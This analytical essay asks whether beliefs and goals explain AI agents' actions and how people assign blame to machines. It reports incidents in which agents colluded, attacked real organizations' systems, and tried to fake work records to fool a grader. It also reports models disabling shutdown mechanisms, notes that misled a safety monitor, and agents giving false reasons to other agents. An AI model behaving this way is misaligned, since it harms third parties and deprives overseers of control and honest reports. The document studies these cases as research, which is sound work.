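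More recordings of the same kind would not help. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the agent reaches the coin and the far right together, so a policy graph would give both desires the same high value. The experimenters had to move the coin to discover which one guided the agent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive mathematical limits on how well anyone can predict it in new environments from its behavior alone. These limits would apply if the hospital moved its robot to a new building.

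The word "belief" needs a separate justification for each method. In a policy graph, the "beliefs" are the observer's counts of what usually follows each action, and the robot may represent nothing like them. The term fits a belief map better, because the map comes from the same experiences as the agent's values and, for table-based agents, accounts for those values exactly. But the agent never uses the map. Yau and colleagues designed it to run alongside training without affecting what the agent learns, so deleting it would not change how the robot drives. A BDI robot, by contrast, uses its stored beliefs to choose its route.

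For a trained network, the nearest equivalent would have to be inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes agents' internal representations so that researchers can judge the agents' behavior against what they represent as well as against the facts. Finding a pattern of activity that appears whenever the corridor is blocked would be a start, but the network might not use that pattern. If engineers could switch it off and the robot then drove into the blocked corridor, they would have good reason to say that the robot had turned away earlier because it took the corridor to be blocked.

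## Do beliefs and goals explain what language-model agents do?

Beliefs are hard to find inside a trained network, but a language-model agent seems to write its beliefs down. Before most actions it produces a chain of thought, a passage of working notes in more or less ordinary language about what it takes to be true and what it is trying to do. In 2026, investigators relied heavily on such notes to explain two sets of security incidents.

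### Why agents joined a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had the messages and the notes of about 1,300 agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain the agents' behavior by citing several beliefs and goals.

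| What the agents believed or wanted | Evidence |
|---|---|
| They believed their task was impossible. | They wrote this, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. |
| They believed a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. | They wrote this, and they kept looking for ways to fake the record after they had worked out the answer. |
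| They wanted to learn how the grader worked. | AI analysts found this motive in the notes of 97 out of 100 agents. |
| They knew the attack was outside their task. | Agents wrote this in several of the 10 to 30 records that the investigators sampled. |
| They wanted to help the other agents. | They wrote this, and some risked their own runs in experiments that could only benefit others. |

The belief about the grader has the best support, partly because it was false. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answer it had worked out. Spending days on faking records would seem senseless unless the agent was cheating and expected a strict check. This explanation also doesn't depend on any single sentence in the notes.

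The evidence about why agents joined the attack is weaker. METR had AI analysts label the notes of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Besides the 97 that wanted to know about the grader, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' records, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also warn that the analyst model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose notes it was reading. The same model had run about 5 percent of the agents involved.

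Behavior that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of a goal than a friendly remark. One agent that still had a very large budget was asked by others to end its run for an experiment, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But another agent in a similar position wrote, "We should obey collective", which sounds more like obedience than generosity. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. In Malle's terms, that training is part of the causal history of the agents' reasons, and it could have produced either motive.

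Separating the two would have required changing the messages an agent received and running it again. The investigators could not do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the model used for about 95 percent of the agents.

### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In July 2026, after reviewing about 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

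In September, Anthropic revised this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The new assessment added experiments in which researchers returned to a point in the record, edited what the model had seen or written, and let the model continue from there many times. If a belief was guiding the model, evidence against it should have changed what the model did.

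| Model and what it wrote | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5: this internet is simulated | Signs that it was real | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11, but went ahead just as often (about 45 percent). |
| Claude Mythos 5: this internet is simulated | A line stating outright that the host was real | It never went ahead by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays. |
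| An internal research model: this is a replica of the internet | A sentence in its own notes stating that the situation was real | It backed off in every replay, compared with 14 percent after a neutral sentence. |
| Claude Opus 4.7: the target is real but part of the exercise | A record of a real business several years old | It acted against the target in 67 percent of replays, compared with 69 without the record. |
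| Claude Opus 4.7: the target is real but part of the exercise | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in 23 percent of replays, mostly just by reading pages or data. |

Opus 4.7 behaved like an agent that thought it had permission. More evidence that the target was real made no difference, since the model already accepted this, but evidence against permission made a large difference. However, the model does not seem to have examined its belief that it had permission very well. When asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it did not have permission.

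Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. Its belief that it was in a simulation can't have been the whole reason for its actions if it went ahead just as often after writing that the target might be real. But an outright statement that the target was real did stop it from using its original route, so whether the target was real mattered to some extent. Anthropic describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. An agent that stops only when it is certain of doing harm is reckless even if it thinks harm is unlikely.

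To test for bias, the researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of real systems. In its notes during the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment only 1 percent of the time. It could evidently recognize the signs, but rarely did so during the task.

There is also some reason to doubt that the model's statements were sincere. When researchers paused the record and asked about real-world harm, the model admitted in 13 percent of its answers that such harm was possible. The figure was 27 percent when they described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 points where the notes called the environment simulated. Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence because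 the tools' output is sometimes made up.

Beliefs and goals don't explain one result very well. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the researchers reminded it of the limits of its task just before its next action, but in only 40 percent when they placed the same reminder three steps earlier. A wish to finish the task doesn't explain why three steps of the model's own work should weaken the reminder's effect so much. To explain that, we need to know how strongly language models respond to the most recent text.

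### The case for taking beliefs and desires literally

Investigators could use "believed" and "wanted" as shorthand without holding that the agents had mental states. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend taking such words literally. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each combine a language model with a file of observations, plans and goals written in English. One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

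Several philosophical theories imply that this resident wanted to hold a party. For dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. Interpretationists such as Dennett would agree that the resident wanted to hold a party, because that goal makes sense of its many conversations. Neither view requires the agent to have any particular internal structure.

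Other theories of belief are stricter. Eric Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief, so on his view an agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. Representationalists such as Fodor, probably the majority of philosophers of mind, require the right internal states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories they consider.

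On these functional theories, though, an agent can write a sentence without believing it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify a Smallville resident's belief with a sentence in its memory file because the software uses such sentences to form the resident's plans. A sentence in an agent's notes that has no effect on what the agent does does not play that role. By this standard, there is a fairly good case that Opus 4.7 believed it had permission, and a much weaker case that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation.

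In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious position that they call modest inflationism. They argue that people's readiness to attribute mental states to language models is a reasonable starting point, which evidence can overturn. They apply this to states such as knowledge, belief and desire, which philosophers can define without assuming much about the nature of minds, and urge greater caution about consciousness. Part of their argument, which comes from Alan Turing, is that if a lifetime of letters would convince us that a pen pal had a mind, it would be arbitrary to change our view only because the pen pal turned out to be a machine.

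Skeptics often reply that if a language model understood a task, it wouldn't fail when someone slightly reworded it. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a failure can have other causes. Language models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks and do not see the individual letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The same distinction between having an ability and using it applies to Mythos 5, which could recognize a real system when it saw the evidence in isolation. With this distinction, one can defend the claim that the model had the relevant knowledge, but not that this knowledge guided its actions.

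Dennett also offers a practical defense, that such attributions help people predict behavior. An experiment in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) indicates how much such predictions can achieve. Four employees of an imaginary company have their AI agents divide some work. Private messages reveal that two of the employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because he has harassed them. Either Alice or Carol has to work with him, and another agent keeps asking for reasons.

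An observer who assumes that Alice's agent wants to keep her away from Bob, and that it knows the reason is confidential, can predict that the agent will ask for the other task and avoid giving the real reason. Of 140 agents running on seven models, 135 pursued the preference. Agents revealed the preference in 71 percent of cases without an instruction about confidentiality, 29 percent with a moderate one and 1 percent with a strong one. Nobody had told the agents to avoid Bob, so an observer who considered only their explicit instructions would have missed what they were mainly trying to do. But as with Dennett's mathematicians, the prediction works for all seven models because it assumes little about how any of them works.

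### The case against

A language model can also behave like an agent with beliefs by playing a part. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as role-playing a character. On this view, the beliefs and desires belong to the character, much as Donald Duck's anger belongs to Donald and not to the animator. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) list role-play as one of four processes that can produce the same behavior, along with following ambiguous instructions, a habit of finishing tasks that was rewarded in training, and a genuine internal goal.

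Role-play is a serious possibility for Mythos 5, since Anthropic had given it a fictional scenario. A model that continues the fiction will keep describing its environment as a simulation whatever evidence it finds. This would explain why its notes didn't match its actions, but not why a plain statement that the host was real changed its behavior. The organizations whose systems the models entered would also have been no better off if the models had only been playing a character that wanted to break in.

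Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, with 1970s research on ape language. Several teams taught apes to sign and reported that the apes could hold simple conversations. Herbert Terrace then studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that much of Nim's signing imitated or responded to his teachers. According to Gupta and colleagues, Summerfield's group finds that scheming researchers similarly rely on anecdotes, attribute human traits to models too readily and use mental language that the evidence doesn't support.

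METR's account is open to some of this criticism, since it relies a lot on a few striking quotations to convey what the agents were like. But the parallel is limited, because Anthropic's researchers did almost exactly what Terrace could not do with Nim, which was to return him to an earlier moment, change what the teacher had just signed, and watch him respond a hundred more times.

Gupta and colleagues would still allow words like "deception" or "goal", but they distinguish three kinds of evidence and want researchers to match each claim to the right kind.

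| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example from the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral: what the model does | A defined behavior and how often it occurs under stated conditions | About 700 agents took part in the attack. |
| Functional: what the behavior leads to | An effect that recurs across reasonable variations, whatever the model intended | Mythos 5's notes about a simulation misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1 percent of its actions with the notes and 50 percent without them. |
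| Causal: why the model does it | Interventions, and tests of other explanations | A notice that access was not permitted made Opus 4.7 much less likely to act. |

The monitor example is a single incident, so it would need to be repeated before it met their functional standard. A study can provide causal evidence without first showing any wider effect. Gupta and colleagues' main complaint is that researchers make a causal claim by describing intentions when they have only measured behavior.

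By this standard, METR's statement that agents joined mainly to learn about the grader is a causal claim with behavioral support, though the investigators hedge it by writing that the attack "seemed" to have this motive. The figure of 97 out of 100 also calls for caution, because such figures can depend on the choice of AI judge and cutoff. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of model answers with different judges and cutoffs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Anthropic trusts differences between its experimental conditions more than any single percentage from an AI judge.

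Anthropic's edits provide causal evidence that a notice about permission in the model's input affects what Opus 4.7 does, but they don't show what changes inside the model. As an example of evidence for an internal cause, Gupta and colleagues cite work from 2024 on why models refuse harmful requests. When researchers removed a pattern of activity that seemed to produce refusals, the models stopped refusing, and their general abilities stayed about the same. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the beliefs in these incidents.

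Critics could object that people explain one another by beliefs every day without examining their brains. Roughly, Grzankowski and colleagues would attribute simple mental states until something counts against them, while Gupta and colleagues would withhold a claim about intent until an intervention supports it. The first policy is reasonable for someone who only has to predict what an agent will do next. It is riskier for a developer who has to fix the agent, because a false belief, a habit of finishing tasks and a role it is playing each require a different fix. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioral evidence can justify monitoring a model or investigating it further, so their standard need not delay precautions.

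### Do agents resist shutdown to preserve themselves?

The dispute over shutdown shows why separating these explanations can matter. Schlatter and colleagues gave language models simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

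There are at least two other explanations. The models had instructions both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may not have known which took priority. Or training may have taught them to remove anything that prevents them from finishing a task, in which case staying switched on was only a means to finish it. The three explanations lead to different predictions about what the models would do if experimenters changed the setup.

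| Change | If the model wants to survive | If it is unsure which instruction comes first | If it wants to finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states that the shutdown takes priority | It still interferes | It complies | It may still interfere |
| The model can finish the task before the shutdown | It still interferes | It complies | It complies |
| The shutdown affects a tool needed for the task, but not the model | It complies | It may interfere | It interferes |
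| The prompt states that the model will never run again | It interferes more | No change | No change |

Letting the model finish first is a version of Ward and colleagues' test, which guarantees the outcome an agent might be acting for. If the model then no longer interferes, it was interfering in order to finish.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) made the first of these changes by stating clearly in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, and the models they tested then allowed it. Gupta and colleagues cite this work as evidence that much of the original behavior came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task. The result also counts against a strong desire to survive, though a desire too weak to override a clear order would produce the same result.

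Ambiguous instructions may not fully explain the interference, however. In later experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, some models still interfered despite more explicit instructions, and they were more likely to do so when told that they would never run again. Self-preservation and role-play both predict this result, the latter because machines that fight back when they learn of their permanent end are familiar characters in fiction. Gupta and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the results may not yet distinguish self-preservation from the alternatives.

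Several agents in the security incidents seem to have treated continuing as a means to a result, which is some indirect evidence about the shutdown experiments. Several of the agents that METR studied agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, which would be odd if they valued their own survival. In a fourth incident that Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task it could no longer complete. Anthropic's research model also gave up in every replay in which researchers let it quit without a penalty soon after its original target had disappeared. But these were different models in different situations, so the incidents don't settle what the models in the shutdown experiments were doing.

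### Stated reasons and the reasons that moved the agent

An agent's own account of its reasons is useful evidence, but often a poor guide to why it acted. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Agents can also mislead one another about their reasons. In the study by Taraz and colleagues, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob either made false claims about skills or schedules or presented a true but minor consideration as their real reason. An agent's predictions of its own behavior can be just as unreliable. When Anthropic asked its research model whether it would proceed if it knew that a target was real, the model answered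 no in 225 of 300 responses, but carried on with its task in 210 of those, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did. Still, written reasons can affect what an agent does. Inserting a single sentence about whether the situation was real made the same model stop every time or never, depending on what the sentence said. To find out whether a reason the model wrote itself had controlled its actions, researchers would have to remove that reason and see whether the model still acted.

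## How do an agent's justifications affect blame?

An agent's stated reasons can change how people judge it, even if those reasons had no influence on what it did. Suppose a hospital keeps one elevator free for emergencies, and a nurse asks a delivery robot why it rode in it. If the robot answers, "I wanted to arrive by noon," it gives its reason but doesn't justify the ride. If it answers, "The patient needed the drug at once," it also appeals to a norm that hospital staff share, that urgent treatment comes before keeping an elevator free.

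The answer about noon only explains the ride, while the answer about the patient is also a justification, meant to show that the ride was right or permitted. A good justification can still be a bad explanation. For example, the robot's settings might attach a large penalty to lateness and a tiny one to using that elevator, so that it would have taken the same ride with a load of clean linen. In that case, the ride may have been right if the patient did need the drug, but that need did not affect the robot's choice.

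### From a broken rule to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish blaming someone from judging that an act was wrong. People can call an act wrong without explaining why, but to blame someone they have to offer grounds, such as that she did it on purpose or could have prevented it. These grounds, which Malle and colleagues call warrant, give the accused something specific to dispute. In one study the paper cites, offenders contested 95 percent of the complaints that people made to them directly.

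Their Path Model of Blame describes what an observer has to settle before blaming an agent. The observer first notices an event that violates a norm, such as a delivery robot in the emergency elevator, and then asks whether an agent caused it. The agent also has to be morally eligible, meaning that the norm applies to it in its role and that it can understand the norm, remember it and adjust its behavior. People don't blame infants because infants can't do this.

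Next, the observer judges whether the agent acted intentionally. If it did, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and blames it slightly if they justify the act and severely if they don't. If the act was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it. The observer blames the agent only if it had both.

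The accused can dispute any of these points, and so can a robot.

| Point in dispute | The robot's answer | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone broke a rule | "This was an emergency trip." | A late delivery is not an emergency. |
| Who caused it | "A visitor pushed me in." | The camera shows you driving in. |
| Moral eligibility | "I can't follow rules about elevators." | Then you shouldn't be out here alone. |
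| Intention | "I took it for the service elevator." | You should have checked. |
| Reasons | "The patient needed the drug at once." | The ward had a spare dose. |
| Obligation | "Keeping it free is the porters' job." | It is everyone's job. |
| Capacity | "My map doesn't mark it as reserved." | There is a sign on the door. |

Malle and colleagues reserve "justification" for socially acceptable reasons for an intentional act, and "excuse" for causes of an unintentional event that the agent could not have prevented. Denying intention rarely works by itself, because the observer then considers whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. Denying obligation rarely works either, because most norms require people to prevent a harm as well as not to cause it on purpose. A person who denies being eligible for moral judgment can avoid blame completely but loses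 standing in the community. In the case of a hospital robot, most of that loss of standing would fall on the hospital, for using a machine that can't follow its rules.

A justifying belief can be mistaken as long as it is sensible, but a justifying desire has to be one that other people value. The worse the violation, the stronger the justification must be. A patient's need for a drug might justify an empty elevator ride but not one that delayed a resuscitation team. There is some evidence that citing a belief reduces blame more than citing a desire. Of the robot's two answers, "I wanted to arrive by noon" states a desire and "the patient needed the drug at once" states a belief, so a researcher who tested only those two sentences could not tell whether a difference in blame came from the appeal to a norm or from the type of reason.

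### Does the answer come too late?

If Malle and colleagues are right, new information about an agent's reasons should change how much people blame it. Alicke (2000), however, proposes in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* that people react spontaneously to a harmful event, and that a negative reaction leads them to review the evidence in a way that favors blame. A nurse who already dislikes the robot would then look for faults in its justification, even if the justification was good.

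Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that the way people blame victims may be an exception to models like this one. Malle and colleagues think their model covers such cases. They cite research in which observers who dwelt on what a rape victim could have done differently thought the assault more preventable and blamed her more. This is a reasonable defense of the model as a description of how people assign blame. But if observers can reach an unfair verdict by asking the questions the model describes, then having asked them is not evidence that the verdict is fair.

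The later paper *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities restrain careless blame by expecting people to support it with evidence. According to the 2014 theory, this pressure is weaker between strangers, who rarely have to justify what they say about each other. It may be weaker still when people blame a robot, because a robot has no friends to defend it.

Malle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown whether emotion makes people skip steps, which would require varying people's feelings and their information separately. They also acknowledge that their model predicts only which of two agents people will blame more, not how much more. It has predicted such rankings well in cases involving AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where a generative AI system had contributed to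 an accidental harm. Judgments about causation, obligation and capacity reliably predicted how the jurors ranked the fault of the victim, the user and the company that ran the system.

### Machines in moral dilemmas

Most experiments on blaming machines vary what the machine decides and leave out any justification it might give. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments, with 316 people in total, that compared a human and a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants more strongly expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They generally thought the human was permitted to make the sacrifice, yet they blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

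*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared people in Japan and the United States. Both groups blamed robots more for failing to intervene, though they differed somewhat in how far they treated robots as moral agents and in which norms they applied to them.

People seem to accept "I couldn't bring myself to kill someone" as a human's reason for standing by. They apparently give a robot less credit for the same restraint, perhaps because they doubt that it felt any reluctance to kill. The experiments don't establish this explanation, since participants may instead hold robots to a different rule about sacrifice. On the Path Model, a different rule would change people's judgment at the first step, before they consider the robot's reasons.

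A military dilemma comes closer to isolating the effect of reasons, because people applied the same rule to every agent. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys about a possible missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would risk a child's life, and canceling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system. More than 80 percent of the participants included in the analysis said the agent should launch, whichever agent it was. But the decision affected blame differently for the human than for the machines.

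The researchers attribute the difference to justifications that participants supplied themselves. A pilot belongs to a chain of command, so people can easily suppose that superiors approved the decision or share responsibility for it. They less readily see a machine as part of such a structure. If this is right, people may assume that somebody sent a porter who takes the emergency elevator and blame her less, while a robot on the same errand would have to say that it was sent.

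The comparison of blame also leaves out many respondents, because it includes only those who were comfortable making moral judgments about the machine. These were 72 percent of respondents for the AI and 51 percent for the drone.

### Following orders

People consider the orders a machine was given when a story states them. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments about an AI that hacks into bank accounts, participants rated blame and causation separately, each from 0 to 100.

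| Who decided what | AI as a cause | AI to blame | User as a cause | User to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 73 | 48 | 49 |

The AI's blame rating was 15 points lower than its causal rating when it was following orders, but only about 5 or 6 points lower when it chose the method itself. An order seems to work partly as a justification, because it gives the AI a reason that people find more acceptable. Participants may also have thought that an AI under orders had no real alternative. They also rated it less able to foresee the outcome (52, compared with 69 when it chose the method), which is odd because an AI instructed to hack a bank should expect the bank to be hacked. Perhaps people attribute less thought in general to a machine that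 is only carrying out instructions.

In a smaller first study of 50 people, Carro and Lagnado also asked participants to explain their ratings. Participants mentioned intent or foreseeability in 26 percent of the responses, autonomy in 20 percent and violations of norms in 18 percent. These are mostly the considerations people cite when they blame one another.

### Reasons that only a person could give

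A justification has to be believable, and people believe some justifications from humans but not from machines. Lebrun and colleagues, whose robots offered drivers money to park, studied how unexplained generosity makes people suspect hidden motives or risks. In a related experiment, also involving Vonasch, an agent offered people a cookie together with $2 and explained that it had been eating cookies with friends. People found this explanation implausible from a robot but not from a human. The implausibility made them more suspicious of the robot, less trusting of it and less likely to accept the offer.

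The justification in the cookie story is for an odd offer, not a broken rule, so the story is not direct evidence about blame. But it suggests that designers can't simply copy the reasons a person would give. "I was worried about the patient" might calm a nurse if a porter says it but irritate her if a robot does. A robot could more plausibly say "The order was marked urgent," because it could know that.

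Whether an agent offers an excuse or a justification may also affect which kind of trust is at stake. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared competence failures with integrity failures in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study of robots that made mistakes. Integrity failures did more damage to people's moral trust in the robot, while competence failures affected their trust in its performance. After either kind of failure, people felt more uncomfortable when the robot denied it than when it apologized or offered compensation.

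Justifying an action is riskier for a robot than excusing it. A robot that blames its map for the elevator ride admits a failure of competence, while one that cites the patient's need admits that it knowingly broke the rule. If the nurse accepts that reason, the robot loses little. But if she later finds out that the ward had a spare dose, she learns that the robot breaks rules on purpose and defends doing so with bad reasons, which is likely to reduce her moral trust in it. A robot would need a way to check that its reason is true before offering it.

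### Are machines fit targets of blame?

One side of this dispute starts from the moral judgments people already make about AI. Most respondents in the drone surveys were willing to judge an AI morally. Even after training in the legal tests of fault, 36 percent of the mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI system itself. Malle and colleagues' description of moral eligibility also doesn't explicitly require consciousness. A robot arguably meets the description if it can store a rule about elevators, recognize when the rule applies and change its route accordingly.

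Blaming a machine could also serve a purpose. Malle and colleagues argue that blaming someone directly works by giving them reasons to act differently next time. A language-model agent can comply with a complaint for the rest of the task. It can still comply with it next week only if its software saves the complaint, so the condition about remembering norms is an obstacle for some agents. With those agents, a nurse who wants the behavior to stop would do better to complain to whoever maintains the robot.

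Opponents can point out that blame is also supposed to get offenders to repair a damaged relationship, which Malle and colleagues say they do through remorse, apology and restitution. A robot can produce an apology, but it has no money for restitution, and it is doubtful that it feels remorse. The more practical worry is that a machine that gives good justifications will draw attention away from the people who built and deployed it. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes a military version of this worry, that soldiers who can blame their technology for failures will take less care to prevent them.

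The Path Model gives some support to this worry. Malle and colleagues discuss an older experiment about a prankster who hides someone's ring in a shampoo bottle. When the prankster accidentally dropped the ring down the drain, people rated the prankster's blame at 7.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. The rating was 5.6 when a second person deliberately flushed the ring away, and 7.2 when the second person did so by accident and the prankster could have foreseen it. The developer of an AI that causes harm is in a similar position to the prankster. If the AI presents the harm as its own considered decision, it may look like the person who deliberately flushed the ring, and people may blame the developer less. If it presents the harm as a foreseeable malfunction, the developer would keep most of the blame. The analogy holds only if people see the AI as a separate agent and not as the developer's tool.

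### How owners hold their companions to account

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, November 2026) found people who credited choices to agents they had set up themselves. The researchers interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, nine of whom described theirs as romantic partners. The companions had lasting memories and could use tools, and some woke on a timer while their owners were away. One owner had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website. She knew she had programmed the wake-up, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment."

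Feng and colleagues suggest that when people credit a choice to the agent, they may lose sight of the developers and users who arranged for it to have that choice, though the study did not measure blame. The researchers inspected twelve open-source projects and found that these arrangements differ widely. Suppose a companion sends an unwanted message at midnight. In one project, the developers' code could have blocked the message, so their checks had a gap. In another, the developers only instructed the model to stay silent in certain cases, and the model may not have followed that instruction. In a third, the software sends whatever the model writes unless the model outputs a special marker, so the design may allow the message. The explanation "I was thinking of you" would sound equally natural in all three cases, but the user could not learn from it who could have prevented the message.

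An agent's reasons can also persuade its owner to loosen her control. After one participant's companion objected that her instructions were too controlling, she deleted many of them. Others mostly held their agents to account by changing what they could do. When one agent altered files on its owner's computer and broke its own messaging connection, the owner restricted it to reading files. Another woman had her agent delete and revise a forum post that revealed her occupation. These ten women are not typical users, but their responses suggest that people can treat an agent's choices as its own and still fix the problem by changing its settings.

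### Who ends up with the blame?

Studies comparing blame for humans and machines have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both it and the human made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. They also describe research using stories based on publicized AI failures. When the story involved a moral violation, participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they did not judge the company, its programmers or the users more harshly. This is some evidence that moral criticism of an AI doesn't always extend to the people who make or use it. In another study, however, people held both developers and users responsible for harms caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more.

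The mock jurors provide the most direct evidence of whom people blame instead when they are not allowed to blame an AI. Each juror judged two cases from a set of four, which included a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

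The AI's share of the blame often went to the user or the victim rather than the company. This happened in 27 to 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is wide partly because it isn't obvious what should count as shifting blame to the user or victim. For example, a juror who only scales up the three remaining shares in proportion will raise the victim's share without having decided anything new about the victim.

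The shift can cost the victim money. Suppose a juror in a case with a loss of $100,000 first assigns 50 percent of the fault to the company, 30 to the AI, 10 to the user and 10 to the victim. If the juror moves the AI's whole share to the company, the victim can claim $90,000 under the common rule that deducts only the victim's own share. If the juror splits it equally between the user and the victim, the victim can claim only $75,000. In that second case, if each party owes only its own share and the user has no money, the victim will receive $50,000.

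Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that a victim could collect the full amount owed from any one of them. The victim in this example could then collect $75,000 from the company, even if the user could pay nothing. But the victim would still lose $15,000 by taking on half of the AI's blame.

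## What do people wrongly infer from an agent's reasons?

An agent's reasons can mislead people even when nobody is looking for someone to blame. If a porter explains to a nurse that she is late because she saw that the corridor was blocked and took the long route, the nurse can also assume that the porter would have stopped to help if the obstacle had been a patient lying on the floor. A delivery robot could truthfully give the same reason even if it would not have stopped for a patient, so the nurse could be wrong to assume that it would.

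From a reason explanation, a listener may also conclude that the agent perceives and understands the situation as a person would (competence), that it has a stable disposition such as helpfulness (character), and that it chose its goal and would pursue it elsewhere (intent). Each conclusion is unwarranted only if it goes beyond what that particular system can do or tends to do, not simply because the agent is a machine.

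### What would justify each conclusion?

A robot's explanation "I saw the corridor was blocked" is good evidence of human-like competence only if the robot can also do the other things a person who saw the corridor could do, such as telling a cart from a patient. Suppose a BDI robot stores the belief "corridor blocked" whenever something fills more than half the corridor's width. It would store the same belief for a linen cart, a group of visitors and a collapsed patient, so a nurse who assumed it could tell them apart would be wrong. A language-model robot with a camera might tell all three apart and call for help when it found the patient. But the hospital would have to test this during real deliveries, because an agent may rarely use such an ability during a task, as happened with Claude Mythos 5.

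"I wanted to help" justifies a conclusion about the robot's character if the robot also helps in other circumstances, including when helping makes it late or its instructions are worded differently. This inference may be more reliable for the BDI robot. If its designers ranked assisting staff above punctuality, it will stop whenever its program recognizes a request for help, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the ranking. This disposition is narrow but stable. A language-model robot might write the same sentence because that morning's instructions told it to be friendly, or because its developers trained it to help under almost any instructions. The nurse can't tell which from the sentence alone; she would need to know how the robot behaves under many different instructions.

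People who conclude that an agent intended something make two claims, that it chose its goal and that it would pursue that goal elsewhere. One can be true without the other. An agent chose its goal if it adopted the goal itself and could have adopted another. It would pursue the goal elsewhere if it keeps doing so after its surroundings change, which experimenters tested in CoinRun by moving the coin. A BDI robot that answers "I wanted to reach the ward" may have chosen its route, but its designers chose the goal. Language-model agents sometimes adopt goals that nobody gave them. Most of the agents that kept an employee away from a colleague who had harassed her did this. It would be fairer to say that those agents chose their goal, but we still couldn't assume that they would protect her in a different task.

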